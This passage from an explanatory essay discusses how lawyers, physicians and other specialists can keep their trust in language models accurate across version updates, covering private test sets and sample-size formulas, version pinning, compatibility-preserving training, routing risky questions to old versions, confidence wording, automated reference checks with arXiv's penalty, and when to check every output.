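None of these studies followed lawyers, physicians or scientists from one version of a language model to the next and compared their trust with the model's measured accuracy. The closest is the diary study of face recognition, whose ten participants knew the older model well. It recorded which model they preferred and found useful, but not where they expected each model to be wrong.

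Studies of professionals have each covered only part of the comparison. Baskaran and colleagues measured how GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions changed, but not whether physicians expected those changes. The survey of British general practitioners recorded only the errors that doctors noticed in AI-written notes, and it didn't follow those doctors through an update. The logistics experts said that frequent changes to their planning system lowered their trust in it, but the system wasn't a language model, and nobody checked whether their lower trust was justified.

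Experts may adjust their trust better than other people do. Wang and Yin cite earlier research in which people with enough domain expertise adjusted their trust as they watched a system's performance change. They also cite a study in which novices expected a model to correct its errors and improve by itself. But experts still use their understanding of the old version to decide which of the new version's answers to check.

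Repeated surveys of professionals' trust would not answer the question without a measure of accuracy. Suppose physicians' trust in a model rises from one year to the next. The model may have improved, its errors may have become harder to notice, or the most sceptical physicians may have stopped using it and dropped out of the survey. The specialist in the earlier example catches a smaller share of the new version's errors. Surveys would show her trust rising as the model improved, so she would seem to have adjusted well, even though she overestimates the new version almost as much as she did the old one.

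To find out whether a physician had adjusted her trust after an update, researchers would have to ask her how often each version is right on each kind of question she uses it for, and then grade a sample of both versions' answers. They would also have to record which answers she checks, because she could correctly say that the new version is worse at recommending doses and still, from habit, check only its diagnoses.

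## Ways to keep trust accurate after an update

A specialist can run a smaller version of that comparison herself by collecting questions from her own work, verifying the answers once, and asking every new version the same questions. This works even when an update is opaque, because she doesn't need to know why answers changed, only which ones did.

### A private test set

Suppose the lawyer collects 60 contracts and lists the clauses a good summary of each should mention. She keeps the set private because developers might train a model on it if it were published, and the model would then do better on those contracts than on new ones.

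Even a perfect score would not rule out errors. The chance of *n* correct summaries in a row is 5% when the true error rate is about 3/*n*. After 60 correct summaries, she can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 5%. With 20 contracts, the limit would be about 14%.

She needs more questions to tell whether one version is better than another. If she tests each version on a separate set, the number of questions per version is about

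*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The constant 7.85 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists. To tell a 20% error rate from a 10% one, she needs about 200 questions per version. To tell 5% from 3%, she needs about 1,500.

Putting the same questions to both versions is usually more efficient. With separate sets, one version may get the harder contracts by chance, much as participants in the face-recognition experiment couldn't tell a different model from a harder portrait. With a shared set, the difficulty is the same for both, and only the questions on which one version is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. If the new version gains a share *g* of all the questions and loses a share *l*, the number she needs is about

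*n* = 7.85 × [*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²] / (*g* − *l*)².

The table applies this to an update that lowers the error rate from 20% to 10%.

| Answers gained | Answers lost | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | About 70 |
| 12% | 2% | About 100 |
| 18% | 8% | About 200 |

In the last row, the two versions' errors are unrelated, so the shared set doesn't reduce the number of questions she needs. She needs fewer when the versions have more errors in common.

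A shared set also shows the lawyer which answers changed. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue in *MUSCLE* that changes matter even when both versions are wrong, because a user may have learned to cope with a familiar mistake. If the old version always left out the governing-law clause, the lawyer may add it out of habit and not notice that the new version leaves out the notice period instead.

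She should choose the contracts at random from her ordinary work. If she includes only those the old version got wrong, she can't tell whether the new version is worse, and including only those it got right would hide any improvement. She should ask each question several times because answers vary by chance. She should also save the old version's answers, since she can't get new ones once the provider retires it.

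The main drawback of grading summaries is the time it takes. If an expert takes 20 minutes to grade one, 100 summaries take about 33 hours, and a new version may arrive ten weeks later. Colleagues can share the grading, but those who phrase their requests differently may get different errors.

The argument for test sets is mainly statistical. The face-recognition diary study supports it indirectly to some extent, because users who could compare both models' results noticed specific gains and losses. A lawyer who learns from a test set that the new version omits notice periods still has to change which clauses she checks.

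### Staying on one version

An organisation can postpone all this by staying on one version of a model. Businesses that connect their own software to a model can often request a version from a specific date, but people who use the ChatGPT website can't. An organisation can also run an open-weight model on its own machines for as long as it likes, if it accepts the expense and the risk that the model may soon be out of date.

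Answers can change even when the model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the negative flips that occur when a system changes only its retriever, the part that finds documents for the model to use. A law firm that wants stable answers would therefore have to freeze its search tool as well as the model, but it would still want new judgments added to the database.

Staying on an old version also means missing improvements. In the relevance-grading study, Yu and colleagues report a loss of 6.7% when they replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and of 21.8% when they switched back. If both figures are shares of all judgments, as the study's other figures appear to be, the newer model was about 15 percentage points more accurate.

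Whether the upgrade is worthwhile depends on how fast users adjust. Under the payoffs of the assembly-line game, a user who knows exactly which of Llama 3's judgments are right loses 134 points per 100 judgments if she relies on the same ones after the upgrade to Llama 3.1. Once she has learned the new model's errors equally well, she gains 60 points per 100. She therefore comes out ahead if she uses what she has learned for a little over twice as long as she took to learn it.

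Staying on a fixed model version is useful mainly because it gives people time to test the replacement before they depend on it. That time ends when the provider retires the old version. OpenAI's 2026 notice gave developers three to six months, which is long enough to run a test set but doesn't let them avoid the change.

### Training the new version to keep old answers right

Developers can reduce the problem at its source by penalising a new model for getting wrong what the old one got right. Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss, which measures how bad its answers are. For a classifier that gives the correct answer a probability *p*, the ordinary loss is −ln *p*, or 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.9. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

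new loss = ordinary loss + *w* × dissonance.

Dissonance equals the ordinary loss on cases the old model got right and zero on all others. The developer chooses its weight, *w*. If *w* is 2, the new model's loss on a case the old model got right counts three times as much as its loss on a case the old model got wrong.

Bansal and colleagues tried this on their classifiers for predicting reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults. They could increase compatibility to roughly the middle of the range with little loss of accuracy, but further increases reduced accuracy much more. They also tried training the new model to match the old one's probabilities, either on every case or only where the old model was right. Both methods did worse than the dissonance term, because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable.

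In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff and colleagues adapted the idea to language models that developers had specialised for a task by training a small add-on called an adapter. When the underlying model changes, the developer has to train a new adapter. MUSCLE then trains the new adapter further, comparing each predicted word or word fragment with the correct one. It pulls the adapter towards the new model's probabilities when the prediction is right and towards the old model's when it is wrong.

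The method reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 on a language understanding test. A 40% reduction would lower a negative flip rate from 10% to 6%, so users would still have new errors to find. The models date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. The method also needs a separate adapter and a set of correct answers for each task, which would be hard to provide for a general chatbot.

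Echterhoff and colleagues also cite an earlier proposal to average the weights of the old and new models. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a later training method. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* addresses a narrower change, in which developers teach a model that answers questions about images to decline those it can't answer. Its method, ReFrain, can withhold an answer but not change it, and it limits how many correct answers the model withholds. Users still lose some right answers, but they can see that an answer is missing, whereas an ordinary negative flip is easy to overlook.

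In the assembly-line game, workers did better after an update that added no new errors, so compatibility can help people as well as improve a score. But a specialist can't train the model, and developers have to decide whose old answers to protect. Someone who skips two versions needs the new model to be compatible with an older one that the developer may no longer use for comparison.

Developers could also explain to users what changed. Bansal and colleagues doubt that such explanations can replace compatibility, because updates are frequent and can change many answers, often with no pattern a person could follow. A short list of the kinds of questions the model now answers less accurately would still help the lawyer decide what to test.

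### Sending risky questions back to the old version

A provider that keeps the old version running can use it for questions the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this on three of their updates. They ranked questions by a sign of risk, such as how much the two versions' probabilities differed for the same text, and sent the riskiest 10% to the old model. The table compares the results with those from using only the new model.

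| Update | Test | Lost answers recovered | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | School mathematics | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Short programs (MBPP) | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Short programs (HumanEval) | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Choosing questions at random would have recovered about 10% of the lost answers, so the signals did identify some of the risk. But the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly. Only the Gemma update showed a clear net gain, and it was small. The figures imply that the old model recovered five answers and lost two on a test of 164 questions.

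Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a provider that had to choose beforehand might do worse. The new model's own confidence, for example, would have recovered 40% of the lost answers for the Qwen update but none for the Gemma update. Signals that compare versions also require running both models on every question.

Such a system could also be harder for users to learn, like other services that route questions between models. Sheng and Lu suggest sending high-stakes questions to a human reviewer instead. A specialist reviewing a flagged answer could keep it if it was right, which would avoid most of the losses that made the old model a poor backup.

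### Wording that reflects the model's confidence

Users could adjust more easily if a model flagged its uncertain answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. In a second experiment, they gave 179 people, again mostly without specialist knowledge, explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations also varied in length, and the shortest contained only the answer and the statement of certainty.

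Participants' confidence in an answer closely followed its wording. They were also more confident after reading longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers had varied the wording without regard to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, they kept only the responses in which wording and confidence agreed, such as those where "I am not sure" accompanied a low-confidence answer. For these responses, participants' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using selected responses, so no participant had used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

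Better estimates did not lead to more correct answers on the multiple-choice questions, because participants rarely knew enough to improve on an answer they doubted. A domain expert could investigate such an answer. Steyvers and colleagues found no sign that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject judged the models' answers better, but they didn't test anyone's actual expertise.

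Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested how an AI system's expressions of uncertainty affect people's reliance on its answers. They asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions, most with answers from a fictional AI search engine. Participants who saw phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" at the start of some answers agreed with the system less often and answered more questions correctly than those who saw none. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. Participants still accepted some wrong answers.

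Kim and colleagues attached expressions of doubt to right and wrong answers at random, so the expressions gave participants no information about which answers were wrong. The expressions seem to have helped by making people more careful in general, but a specialist with limited time needs to know which answers to check.

An update can also change what a doubtful phrase means. Suppose 20 of an old version's 100 answers contain doubtful phrases, and 76 of the other 80 are right. A new version is more accurate overall, but only 5 of its 100 answers contain doubtful phrases, and 84 of the other 95 are right. A lawyer who checks only the doubtful answers would accept 4 errors from the old version and 11 from the new one.

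Results from Steyvers and colleagues show that this could happen. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 tended to be overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident on short-answer ones. The questions differed as well as the models, but a developer who reused the same confidence limits for "I am not sure" could still end up with a phrase that meant different things in different versions. To keep the meaning constant, the developer would have to measure each version's accuracy at each confidence level and reset the limits. The lawyer can check the result by grouping her test answers by wording and counting how many in each group are right.

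### Checks that work for any version

Institutions can check finished work without knowing which model, if any, helped to write it. Software can search databases for every reference in a manuscript or brief, as the audits of published papers did. It keeps checking every reference even after a long run of correct ones, so it can make up for people who check less as models improve. But a search for titles can't detect when a real source doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

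False alarms are also a problem when fabricated references are rare. Suppose a tool catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. If 0.27% of references are fabricated, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central, only about one flag in five will be correct. If the tool checked legal drafts in which 6.57% of references were fabricated, the rate for GPT-5.1, almost nine in ten flags would be correct. A journal or preprint server therefore needs people to check flagged references before it penalises anyone.

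In May 2026, arXiv clarified its penalty for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. 404 Media reported that arXiv bans them for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check, such as hallucinated references or a chatbot's comments left in the text. A moderator flags the paper, the chair of the subject section must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal (ETV Bharat, 2026). After the ban, authors may have to get papers through peer review elsewhere before posting them on arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requirement depends on the reason for the suspension and typically ends after three such papers.

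The penalty gives authors a reason to check references whatever model they use. It is meant to lower *m* in the earlier formula, the share of invented references that nobody checks. Some researchers call it unfair. Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes the economist James Miller, who asked how a co-author could verify a citation in a language he doesn't know. One reply is that someone on the team should be able to check it, although arXiv normally holds all the authors responsible if nobody does.

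Enforcement is the harder problem. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted it could be policed at that scale. Submissions had doubled in two years, and moderators were struggling to keep up (Gault, 2026). Since October 1, arXiv has limited each author to two submissions a month (澎湃新闻, 2026, citing *Nature*). It still received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

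A reference search checks for the same thing whichever model wrote the text, but tools that look for other signs of careless AI use can go out of date. Sigurðsson said that such tools have a short useful life because AI systems change and authors react to arXiv's measures, so much of the work is testing and installing new ones. It is also too early to credit the ban with any fall in fabricated references, because models and authors' habits are changing at the same time.

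### When to check everything

For some kinds of answer, the lawyer should check every one instead of trying to learn when the model is right. Let *c* be the cost of checking an answer and *L* the cost of missing an error. If a check catches every error, it is worthwhile whenever the error rate is above

*c* / *L*.

To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than this, and that she can therefore safely stop checking, she would need about 3*L*/*c* correct answers in a row. At a cost of *c* each, those checks would cost about 3*L* in total, as much as missing three errors, whatever the value of *c*. She may have to repeat them after an update.

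Suppose a lawyer needs a minute to confirm that a case exists, and an invented case in a filing would create 50 hours of extra work. Checking every citation saves her time if more than one in 3,000 is invented. To rule out a rate that high, she would need to see about 9,000 correct citations in a row. At 20 a day, that would take 450 working days, and the model would have changed several times by then. She should look up every citation or have software do it.

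If a contract summary takes 20 minutes to check and a missed clause adds 20 hours of work, she would need about 180 correct summaries in a row before she could stop checking. At five a day, that would take about seven weeks. If a new version arrives every ten weeks, she would have only three weeks to benefit. If her firm could keep the same version for a year, she would have more than ten months. Keeping the same version is therefore most valuable for work that takes a long time to check.

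Checking every output also makes sense only if checking takes much less time than doing the work. If the lawyer has to read the whole contract to check each summary, she may save no time by using the model. She then has to either learn which summaries she can accept without checking or write the summaries herself.
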